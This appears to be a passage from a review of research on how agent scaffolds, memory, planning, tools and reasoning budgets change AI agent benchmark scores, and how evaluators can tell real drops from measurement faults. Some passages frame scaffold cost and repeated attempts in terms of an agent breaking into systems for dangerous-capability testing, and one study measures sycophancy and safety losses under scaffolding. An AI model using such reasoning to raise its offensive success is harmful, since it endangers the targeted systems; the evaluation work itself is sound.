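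Vats and Golev ran a more controlled test in July, reported in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026). They gave two models the same 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK). Each model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and chance could explain every difference except perhaps the largest. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks for some model-scaffold combinations than the pass rates imply, which would make the largest difference 10 points.

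The three scaffolds had similar average scores but tended to fail in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. On eight tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, OpenHands succeeded in 69% of runs and the other two in 38%. With only 16 runs per scaffold, the difference may be luck.

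Newer versions of a scaffold aren't reliably better. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding scaffold, with the same model. They used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in which the agent must write a fix that passes the project's tests. The average release fixed 30.5% of the bugs. The correlation between release order and success was weak (0.208) and not statistically significant, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score, 39%. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones.

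Some releases probably helped or hurt the model, although the gains didn't accumulate into an upward trend. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran each of the 35 releases twice, and the two runs agreed on 87.7% of task outcomes. If all the releases had been equally good, the variation between runs would have spread their scores over roughly 10 points. The actual scores ranged from 23% to 39%, a spread of 16 points. The ten-minute limit on each task may have held back later releases, which took 18% more turns on average.

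### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

Most of these studies run each combination of model and scaffold only once or twice, which is a serious weakness because agents take different paths each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points even when the setup is unchanged, a difference at least as large as many reported scaffold gains.

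Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and reran many of the combinations unchanged to measure how much outcomes vary between identical runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

Even if switching scaffolds changes the same share of task outcomes as rerunning one, the two scaffolds may not be equally good. A rerun turns some passes into failures and some failures into passes, while switching to a better scaffold might only turn failures into passes. Liu and Han therefore also estimated the differences in pass rate on a larger set of 445 tasks, using four of the models. In eight of 12 comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points with 90% confidence. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds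 scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode. That difference would have been statistically significant on its own, but it wasn't when both runs were combined.

There were exceptions, which matter to anyone testing a single model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds on the larger set. The likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase fits this explanation but could still be due to chance.

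With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored highest on the 45 hardest tasks, solving 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. An evaluator who had picked a scaffold by testing Qwen would have rejected OpenCode, the best one for DeepSeek on these tasks. On the larger set of mostly easier tasks, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with DeepSeek, so those results would not have revealed OpenCode's advantage on the hardest ones.

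### Costs and rankings

Scaffolds that solve similar numbers of tasks can differ widely in token use and cost. In Vats and Golev's experiment, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. It took only slightly more turns, so most of the difference came from the amount of text per turn. Liu and Han found smaller differences. With some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much.

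The largest figure comes from *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), a blog post by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues that reanalysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of accuracy and cost results. The post mainly compared the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code, with specialist scaffolds associated with particular benchmarks. In the strongest cases, the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about one hundredth of the price. The post estimates that falling AI model prices would take roughly two years to deliver the same saving.

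A scaffold's cost matters for dangerous abilities because a cheaper one lets an attacker make more attempts on the same budget. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each try, and the tries are independent. Over 40 tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 98.5%. Real attempts are less independent, and some targets would notice the first failure. Even so, two scaffolds with equal scores per attempt can pose quite different risks if one costs 40 times as much as the other.

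Whether a specialist scaffold helped depended on the benchmark and the model. On ScienceAgentBench, it made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one raised some models' scores and lowered others', sometimes while raising their costs. Any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their relative order after the switch, where 50% would mean the two rankings were unrelated. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the specialist scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely, so the same advantages might not appear on new tasks.

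Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from the same leaderboard, separating differences between models from differences between tasks and scaffolds. They estimated how reliably each of nine benchmarks could rank agents and the models inside them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. A benchmark can therefore reliably identify the better of two agents while leaving much doubt about which one uses the better model.

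Adding tasks doesn't remove that doubt. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by no more than about 0.10, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Only testing more scaffolds can reduce the remaining uncertainty, which is about how the models would do in other scaffolds.

The two analyses seem to conflict on one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard. Hardy and colleagues found that model rankings were more consistent across scaffolds there than on any other benchmark, while Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude Code tended to reverse the ranking from another scaffold. This is probably because the Claude Code results cover only Anthropic's models, and the order of a few closely related models can easily change even if scaffolds produce similar rankings across all models.

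### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that "changing the scaffold" covers very different experiments. Claude Code and OpenCode are both mature products with file tools, long instructions and a way to shorten old history, so we would expect their scores to differ less than those of a bare loop and a system with three roles. Some large gaps come from a poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark, which is a measurement fault more than a result of the scaffold's design. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five scaffolds in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

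The table compares how many percentage points scores moved when only the scaffold changed and when only the model changed. The first row comes from *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an analysis of public entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard. Liu and Han summarise the results of Agents' Last Exam, a broader benchmark.

| Source | Spread across scaffolds, same model | Spread across models, same scaffold |
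|---|---|---|
| *Coding Agents Have Converged* | 15.6 (median) | 12.0 (median) |
| Vats and Golev | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
| Agents' Last Exam, in Liu and Han | 4.9 (five scaffolds) | 16.8 (12 models) |

Scaffolds made a larger difference than models only in the leaderboard row, which is also the least controlled. Teams chose which model to submit and how much effort to put into it. One team submitted nominally the same scaffold and model three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. In the last row, comparing 12 models with only five scaffolds makes a wider spread for models more likely, because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of items compared.

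The effect of a scaffold also depends on the token budget. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model's context to 20,480 tokens and compared two ways of handling a conversation that was getting too long. One kept the full conversation in order and solved 43 of 169 software tasks. The other shortened old tool results, intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled, and solved 72. A good method for discarding text helps more when space is short, so this large effect is compatible with the small ones that Liu and Han found under ordinary limits.

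When scaffolds are compared without a fixed compute budget, a higher score may reflect more computation. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it ran into difficulty, after which a simple program told it to continue. Average scores on a set of visual puzzle games rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, but the runs also cost more, and Rodionov couldn't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the extra computation. Researchers need to separate the two to judge which scaffold is better designed, but an evaluator looking for a model's best performance can use either.

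**The same scaffold change can help one model and hurt another**, depending on how well it suits each model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that ready-made tools helped models that were poor at using a shell, while models that were good at it did better with the shell alone. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern on customer-service tasks, where adding worked examples to the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 its joint-best score and Haiku 4.5 its second-worst. Each combination of model and scaffold was tested on only 15 tasks, so the ordering could easily change in a rerun.

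The remaining disagreement comes from how researchers divide the variation in scores. *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, which uses IBM's Exgentic framework to test general-purpose agents on six benchmarks, calls model choice "still the dominant factor". Rodionov describes the accompanying paper in similar terms, adding that the agent's design still matters for a given model. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on between 62% and 73% of tasks in four different agents, at a cost of $3.78 to $8.54 per task.

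*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports a more lopsided result from over 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Success also varied more between models than between scaffolds in nearly every environment. But the experiment's design left little variation for the scaffold to explain. It compared only two scaffolds, both simple loops that let a model call tools, while its three models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

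Even with a wide choice of scaffolds, a small share of the variation can conceal large effects. The score of model m in scaffold a can be written as

score(m, a) = overall average + model effect(m) + scaffold effect(a) + interaction(m, a).

The scaffold effect is the part that a scaffold adds or subtracts for all the models on average. As with two components of a scaffold, the interaction is whatever depends on the particular pairing. Take two invented models in two invented scaffolds:

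| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both scaffolds average 50%, so the scaffold effect explains none of the variation. The model effect explains half, and the interaction explains the rest. Yet switching scaffolds changes each model's score by 20 points. Reporting only the scaffold and model effects would make the scaffold look irrelevant, even though it strongly affects both scores. Starace found strong statistical evidence of this kind of interaction on GAIA, and Liu and Han's results for OpenCode show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

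Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do, the opposite of the Exgentic team's conclusion. But they asked a different question, because they first removed the part of performance that price and benchmark can predict, then compared how much models and scaffolds each add. Stronger models usually cost more, so adjusting for price also removes some of the difference between models. Hardy and colleagues, who didn't adjust for price, found no clear sign that either models or scaffolds varied more overall, but they did find an 84% probability that scaffolds had the larger effect on which individual tasks an agent solved.

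A decision about one new model depends on how much that model's own scores change with the scaffold, including any effect specific to that pairing of model and scaffold. This change could be large even if scaffolds have a small average effect on other models.

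## Why would more memory, planning or tools make an agent worse?

Adding a component leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it can only lower performance by changing what the model reads, which actions it can take or how much of its budget is left for the task. The most systematic evidence comes from Liu's experiment, which tested tools, memory and planning, along with the reasoning prompt and self-review used earlier to show how two ablation designs can conflict.

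### The 32 combinations

On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.233 over ten runs with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. Liu found the gap in one run and then repeated the test, and the gap is still statistically significant without that first run.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same model got 22% right with tools alone and 43% when it also had the reasoning prompt and self-review. Adding planning and memory to these lowered its score to 24%. These scores come from one run of 100 questions, and 43% was the highest score of any combination, so luck probably inflated it.

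To give each component a single number, Liu calculated its Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Imagine building the full scaffold by adding the components one at a time, in every possible order. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it goes in. For n components, with v(S) as the score of a scaffold that contains the set of components S, the value of component i is

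φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S plus i) − v(S)].

Here |S| is the number of components in S, and the fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly those components come before i.

For example, in Liu's first run, the scaffold scored 0.047 with neither planning nor tools, 0.010 with only planning, 0.284 with only tools and 0.204 with both.

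- Planning changes the score by 0.010 − 0.047 = −0.037 if it goes in first, and by 0.204 − 0.284 = −0.080 if it goes in second. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.0585.
- Tools change the score by 0.284 − 0.047 = +0.237 if they go in first, and by 0.204 − 0.010 = +0.194 if they go in second. The average is +0.2155.

The two values add up to 0.157, which is the difference between the scaffold with both components and the scaffold with neither.

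On HotpotQA with all five components, the values were +0.177 for tools, +0.028 for the reasoning prompt, +0.004 for self-review, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Adding planning lowered the score of 15 of the 16 scaffolds without it. On GSM8K, planning again had the lowest value, at −0.057, but memory's value was slightly positive.

The value for tools is hard to interpret because the tools component also includes the command for submitting an answer. Agents without this component had no proper way to submit their work, and all scored below 0.1.

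### Do the components interfere with each other?

Liu calls the effect "cross-component interference" and defines it as any case in which adding a component lowers the score. But this definition also covers a component that lowers the score whatever else the scaffold contains. If components interfere with each other, the drop should depend on which other components are present.

Liu's own statistical test is evidence against interference, since the formula without interactions predicted results better (R² of 0.872 against 0.748, where 1 is a perfect prediction). On this reading, planning lowers performance by about the same amount whichever components it is combined with, so the problem is a bad instruction rather than interference between components.

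However, the good fit comes mostly from one component, tools. Their presence alone explains about 86% of the variation in the 32 scores, and the separate effects of the other four components explain only about two fifths of the rest. The formula could therefore fit well even if those four interfere.

Liu also repeated some of the combinations ten times. The averages from these repeats are more reliable than the single run behind the Shapley values, and they show a different effect of memory.

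| Starting scaffold | Component added | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Planning | 0.233 | 0.222 |
| Tools + reasoning prompt | Planning | 0.215 | 0.181 |
| Tools + reasoning prompt + self-review | Planning | 0.220 | 0.170 |
| Tools | Memory | 0.233 | 0.227 |
| Tools + self-review | Memory | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Tools + planning + reasoning prompt | Memory | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Tools + planning + reasoning prompt + self-review | Memory | 0.170 | 0.177 |

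Memory made almost no difference in any of the four comparisons, so its negative Shapley value was probably noise. Planning lowered the score each time, and by more when the scaffold already had other prompts. This could be because the prompts interfered with each other, but it could also be chance, since scores typically varied by about 0.04 between runs.

The experiment's limits may explain much of the drop in performance. Apart from the tool commands, each component is a short block of text in the prompt. "Memory", for example, is an instruction to keep track of confirmed facts and missing information. The agent had at most four steps and 256 tokens (roughly 190 words) per step. With all five components, it had to fit a plan, a list of known facts, four headings of structured reasoning, a self-assessment and a command into that space. Four steps also leave little history to keep track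 of.

The extra components did less harm to larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B, adding self-review to tools raised the HotpotQA score from 0.369 to 0.441, although all five components together scored only 0.372. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tools alone scored 0.396 and all five components scored 0.398, so the extra components no longer lowered the score. Each of these results comes from a single run. The experiment is good evidence that extra prompts can hurt a small model under tight limits, but it gives little reason to think they would hurt a current frontier model.

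Liu looked for a mechanism in the model's internal activity and the randomness of its output but found none. Other experiments, with larger models and longer tasks, provide more evidence about where scaffolding hurts performance.

### Instructions and tools that compete for attention

A model rereads its prompt before every action, and irrelevant text can distract it from the lines that matter. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an automated process to improve a coding scaffold over ten rounds. They then added each improved part separately to the bare starting scaffold and tested it with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2. The parts included middleware, which is code that runs between steps and makes the agent check its work before it finishes.

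| Scaffold | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| + memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| + tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| + middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| + system prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The system prompt was the only part that lowered the overall score, by 2.3 points. It contained 79 lines of general advice on how to work, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the agent could follow this advice only with the other three parts in place. That is plausible, but the loss is about two tasks, and the score can easily vary by that much between runs of the same agent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding scaffolds and found that developers are moving rules about behaviour from prompts into configuration settings, which would also shorten the prompts.

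A longer prompt might itself make an agent worse. Liu tried to rule this out by replacing real components with meaningless padding of the same length. The padded agents scored about 0.03, far below the agents with real components. But agents without tools scored about as badly, so the padding probably replaced the tools. A better control would keep the tools and add the padding.

Long lists of tools are less harmful than one might expect. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5 agent on 454 office tasks. The agent solved 26.0% of them when it could see only the tools that each task was known to need, and 30.2% when it could see a much larger catalogue, though it then used almost three times as many tokens.

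Despite the overall gain, performance fell on some tasks. Ke and colleagues expanded the scaffolds in stages and retested each agent on tasks from earlier stages. The agent still had everything it needed for those tasks, but in the worst cases its performance on them fell by 5.3% as tools were added, 4.0% as skills (written procedures the agent can look up) were added, and 34.7% as other agents were added. The 34.7% drop comes from a benchmark where the agent solved only about 5% of 63 tasks, so a few tasks can change the figure a lot.

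When the pool of agents grew, the lead agent failed some tasks it had solved before. In the logs, its choice of helpers had changed by 25% on those tasks, compared with 13% on tasks it still solved. The lead agent more often failed because it stopped calling the helpers that had made its earlier attempt succeed than because the new helpers distracted it.

A larger library of skills had almost no effect. OpenAI's Codex scaffold solved 18.9% of the office tasks whether it had access to only the relevant skills or all of them. An agent has to look up a skill before it can read the full procedure, so unused skills take up little of the prompt. But GPT-5 looked up almost none of the available skills, so this result doesn't show that it could use a large library well.

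### Notes that mislead

Memory can make an agent worse when the scaffold shows the model an old note and the model acts on it. The note may be wrong or out of date, or it may contain so much detail that the useful fact is hard to find.

*AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of memory in the same scaffold. Its DeliveryBench test simulates a courier in a city and scores the agent by hourly profit. In a basic loop of reasoning and acting, GPT-5 mini earned 8.54 with a simple memory that mainly returned raw observations, and 30.67 with a structured memory that also kept summaries and general lessons. An agent that planned before acting improved from 6.18 to 26.78 with the same change in memory. These are averages of three runs, and the gains are large enough that the format of the memory clearly matters.

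In Ke and colleagues' experiment, a memory of unedited past attempts raised the success rate on office tasks from 30.2% to 33.0%. But on 63 varied computer tasks from Agents' Last Exam, it lowered the average score from 30.0 to 21.4. A memory of distilled lessons raised success on the office tasks to 36.9%. Adding detailed tool descriptions to those lessons lowered it to 30.3%, about the same as with no memory. The descriptions were accurate, so detail alone can cancel the benefit of a good memory.

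Even accurate notes don't help if the model misreads them. On a household task, one of Chen and colleagues' agents had to move some pillows. It put the first one in the right place, then mistook it for the next pillow and picked it up again. The agent kept putting it down and picking it up because its simple record of past steps didn't separate finished work from work still to do.

There is less evidence that outdated notes make agents worse. An agent that learns with a few tools may store habits that no longer suit it when it has many. Ke and colleagues tested this by letting agents learn with the final set of tools from the start. These agents succeeded 37.9% of the time, compared with 38.6% when tools were added in stages, so the earlier notes did no visible harm. For a lead agent with a pool of helpers, success was 20.3% when it learned with the final pool and 18.5% when the pool grew,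 a difference within the variation between runs.

### Plans that the agent doesn't revise

An early plan makes an agent worse when the agent later learns something that should change the plan but follows it anyway. Opus 4.5 did this in METR's test of Claude Code, and Haiku 4.5's low score on GAIA with a plan written in advance fits this explanation.

Liu's result for planning is probably due to the 256-token limit, because each new plan used up space that the model needed for the action. Being stuck with an old plan is a less likely cause, since the prompt told the model to plan before each action, which gave it a chance to revise the plan every time.

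Chen and colleagues' results suggest that some planning failures are caused by what the agent's memory returns. Their planning agent did poorly when its memory returned mostly raw observations and much better when it returned general lessons. A tester who had tried planning only with the first kind of memory could have concluded that planning doesn't suit the model.

### Interfaces that the model hasn't learned

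The missing newlines in Cybench are a simple case of an unfamiliar interface. Chen and colleagues found a less obvious one by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeliveryBench. They trained one version with the plain interface and another with one that had it summarise its history every eight actions. They then tested the untrained model and both trained versions with both the simple and the structured memory.

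| Training | Simple memory | Structured memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 2.90 |
| Plain interface | 5.62 | 4.03 |
| Interface with summaries | 5.83 | 7.07 |

The structured memory helped the untrained model and the model trained with summaries, but it lowered the profit of the model trained on the plain interface. Chen and colleagues think this model had learned to rely on the format it saw in training and hadn't learned to use the new text. The evidence comes from one small model, but the same problem could affect commercial models that developers train in a particular scaffold. A memory that looks useless in a test might then help the same model after a little training with it.

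### Budget spent on overhead

Every plan, check and memory update uses tokens, turns or time that the agent could have spent on the task. This may have no noticeable effect on short tasks but may determine whether the agent completes long ones. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the agent solved 63.3% of the hard tasks with memory alone and 53.3% with all four parts together. The memory, middleware and system prompt all pushed the agent to check its work before finishing, so with the full scaffold it spent turns repeating the same checks.

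This difference is only three tasks out of 30, but it shows a problem with tuning a scaffold to its average score. The automated process used 55 medium tasks and 30 hard ones, so a scaffold could do worse on the hard tasks and still raise the average. An evaluator who cares most about difficult attacks could end up with the wrong scaffold.

Tools can also use up an agent's token budget on tasks that don't need them. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of maths problems that rarely require outside information, the agent still made about 0.4 tool calls per problem and used an average of about 1,800 tokens on tool inputs and outputs. The paper also lists running out of tokens among the agent's main failures.

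### When more reasoning lowers the score

*Brief Is Better* (2026) tested the effect of extra reasoning, which might seem the safest addition because the model can ignore a bad idea before it acts. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 tasks in which it had to choose the right function from several and fill in its inputs. They tested six reasoning budgets, from 0 to 512 tokens.

With no reasoning, the model got 44% of the tasks right. With 32 tokens of reasoning, enough for a sentence or two, it got 64%. With 256 tokens it got 25%, a statistically significant drop from its score with no reasoning. The researchers checked whether the larger budget had forced the model to keep writing after it had finished, and concluded that the reasoning itself had got worse.

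In another test, a template made the model name a function and its main inputs at the start of its reasoning. This worked about as well as 32 tokens of free reasoning, and the model stopped inventing functions that didn't exist. Part of the harm therefore seems to occur when the model chooses the function, and committing to a valid one early prevents it. But this was a very small model making single choices, and an agent that can see an error message and try again may recover from the same mistake.

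More reasoning has mixed effects on stronger models. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about physical experiments from images, compared low and high reasoning effort on 200 questions with six steps each. High effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's score still fell from 70% to 50% on one of the experiments, but that experiment had only ten questions. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons for longer may notice more details in an image, misread some and build on the mistakes.

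In agent tests, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. That count includes ties, so it doesn't mean that more reasoning usually hurts. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents at higher effort often failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort, even when they solved more in total. Variation between runs would also cause some of these failures.

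In other experiments, more reasoning effort clearly helped. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that moving from low to high effort raised an agent's success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Moving from high to maximum effort used more tokens for no measurable gain. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) made the task harder by changing the tools as the agent worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of these sessions at low effort and 90% at high effort. The agent had to work out how the tools had changed, so more reasoning led to fewer failed searches.

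Useful reasoning can lower an agent's score if it makes runs exceed a time limit. Lin and colleagues tuned their scaffold with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, where the tuned scaffold scored 7.3 points higher than the starting one. At extra-high effort, the gain was only 2.3 points, and more runs were counted as failures because they hit the one-hour limit. A longer limit might have restored some of the gain.

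### Scaffolds built for weaker models

A scaffold may include rules that keep a weak model on task, and the same rules may hold back a model that doesn't need them. *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent example. Its agent operates an Android phone and keeps a "playbook" of rules, learned from earlier tasks, about what buttons and menus do. The paper compares this agent with a simpler one on 161 tasks from the MobileWorld benchmark.

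| Model | Simpler agent | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 14.3% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.4% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.7% | 59.6% |

MAPLE nearly doubled the weakest model's score but made no difference to Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.6 Flash completed five fewer tasks with it. Wang and colleagues call this the "scaffolding paradox". They argue that strong models solve unusual cases by exploring, and that the playbook makes them follow a more direct route. Gemini 3.6 Flash did take fewer steps with MAPLE, 20.4 on average instead of 21.7.

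But the number of steps is weak evidence for this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash also took fewer steps with MAPLE and solved more tasks, while Opus took fewer and solved the same number. On AndroidWorld, an easier benchmark, MAPLE helped both of the strongest models. The simpler agent lacked the playbook, had no working memory for the current task, and didn't predict how the screen would change after each action. Any of these three differences could have caused the drop, and a difference of five tasks could also be due to chance.

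Gemini 3.6 Flash may have lost tasks with MAPLE because its reasoning setting was too low for it to use the scaffold, not because it was too capable to need one. It ran at its default medium setting, while the two older Gemini models, which both gained from MAPLE, ran at high. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash-Lite at two settings. MAPLE lowered its success rate from 29.2% to 22.4% with minimal reasoning but raised it from 31.7% to 39.1% with high reasoning, so this model apparently needs more reasoning to benefit from the extra memory. Testing Gemini 3.6 Flash again at the high setting would help to separate the two explanations.

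## How can an evaluator tell a real drop from a faulty measurement?

GPT-4o's largest drop on Cybench came when it worked in a live terminal and solved four of 40 tasks (10%) instead of seven (17.5%). If the drop is real, the agent will tend to do worse on similar tasks whenever someone repeats the test. But a score can also fall by chance, or because the scaffolding changed something other than the agent's performance, such as the question it had to answer or how a program marked the result.

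### Chance

Both agents attempted the same 40 tasks, so the fairest comparison is task by task. Tasks that both solved or both failed don't help to decide which scaffold is better, so McNemar's exact test counts only the tasks where the outcomes differ. If the scaffolds are equally good, each of those tasks is equally likely to favour either one.

The strongest evidence that seven against four could provide is three tasks lost and none gained. The probability that three coin tosses all land the same way is

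2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25,

which is the test's p-value, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the live terminal lost four tasks and gained one, the p-value is 0.375, and it keeps rising as more losses and gains cancel out. No pattern of results behind these two scores could be statistically significant. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a less strict version of the test for pass/fail data, called mid-p, but even that gives 0.125 at best. The live terminal was also the worst of three variants that Zhang and colleagues tried with GPT-4o, and picking out the worst result afterwards makes chance a more likely explanation.

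The exact test can give a significant result with as few as six changed tasks, if all six change in the same direction. Five such changes give a p-value of 0.063, and six give 0.031. GPT-4o solved only seven tasks in the structured shell, so a harmful component could have produced a significant drop only if GPT-4o failed at least six of those seven with it and solved no new ones.

Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, proposes a check based on this arithmetic. Before running an experiment, evaluators count the tasks whose outcome the component could change, and redesign the experiment if there are too few. Sethi had not done this in time for the study itself, which tested components that check an answer, for example by asking the same question in different words, and replace it if the model seems unsure. On one set of maths problems, such a component could have corrected at most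 four wrong answers, so even a perfect one would have failed the test.

In the main comparison, the checking components never replaced an answer on any of the 60 maths problems, so the equal scores there can't show whether checking works. The only improvement was on one problem, where the model gave different answers to identical requests.

A larger test can detect smaller differences. Suppose the true success rates are 17.5% and 10%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of a significant result. With separate tasks for each scaffold, the standard approximation is

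n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.175 × 0.825 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.175 − 0.10)²,

or about 327 tasks per scaffold. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Using the same tasks for both scaffolds usually reduces the number, by an amount that depends on how often their outcomes differ. If they differed on 13% of tasks, as identical reruns did on Liu and Han's hardest software bugs, about 180 would be enough by the large-sample formula discussed in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to do this kind of calculation before they run a test. With only 40 tasks, a real drop of 7.5 points would usually go undetected, so a non-significant result isn't evidence that the component is harmless.

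The choice between one attempt and the best of several can even reverse a result. Take an invented agent that has a 30% chance of solving each of ten tasks and no chance on the other 30. A new component makes it reliable on five of the ten, at 90%, and useless on the rest. If a task has probability p of success on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives these expected scores:

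| | One attempt | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Without the component | 3.0 tasks (7.5%) | 6.6 tasks (16.4%) |
| With the component | 4.5 tasks (11.3%) | 5.0 tasks (12.5%) |

The component helps if the agent gets one attempt and hurts if it gets three, because retries add little on tasks the agent already solves reliably. Both measurements are correct. The one-attempt result is more relevant to an attacker whose target would notice a failure, and the three-attempt result to one who can retry freely.

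### When the scaffold changes the question

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 62,808 responses from six models answering benchmark questions directly and in three scaffolds. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinions to please them), and refusing the right requests. They measure safe behaviour rather than dangerous ability, but the faults Gringras found could occur in either kind of test.

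After exclusions, 60,112 responses remained. A simple loop with tools and a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticised the first one's answer each lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate worker and combines their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually didn't pass the options on to the workers. Gringras logged the text of each call and found signs of answer options in 75 of 150 original questions but in only eight of 423 worker prompts. The final step received the options, so it had to fit the workers' free-form answers to one of them.

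Gringras tested this explanation by putting the options back into every worker's prompt and rerunning five of the models on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. The table shows the number of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
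| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none of it for Llama 4. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from a change in the question, though not for every model. The fix also told the workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery could come from that instruction.

Gringras also checked whether longer reasoning could be the cause. On another set of 200 questions, map-reduce lowered five models' scores by 5.5 to 30 points. A prompt that asked the models to reason first but kept the answer options changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, so extra reasoning alone didn't cause the large losses.

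A test of dangerous knowledge could have the same fault. On MMLU, a benchmark of general academic knowledge, five models averaged 85.4% with answer options and 76.2% on the same questions without them. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the others. On the sycophancy questions, removing the options raised the safety score by 19.6 points, so an evaluator can't assume that a change of format always lowers scores.

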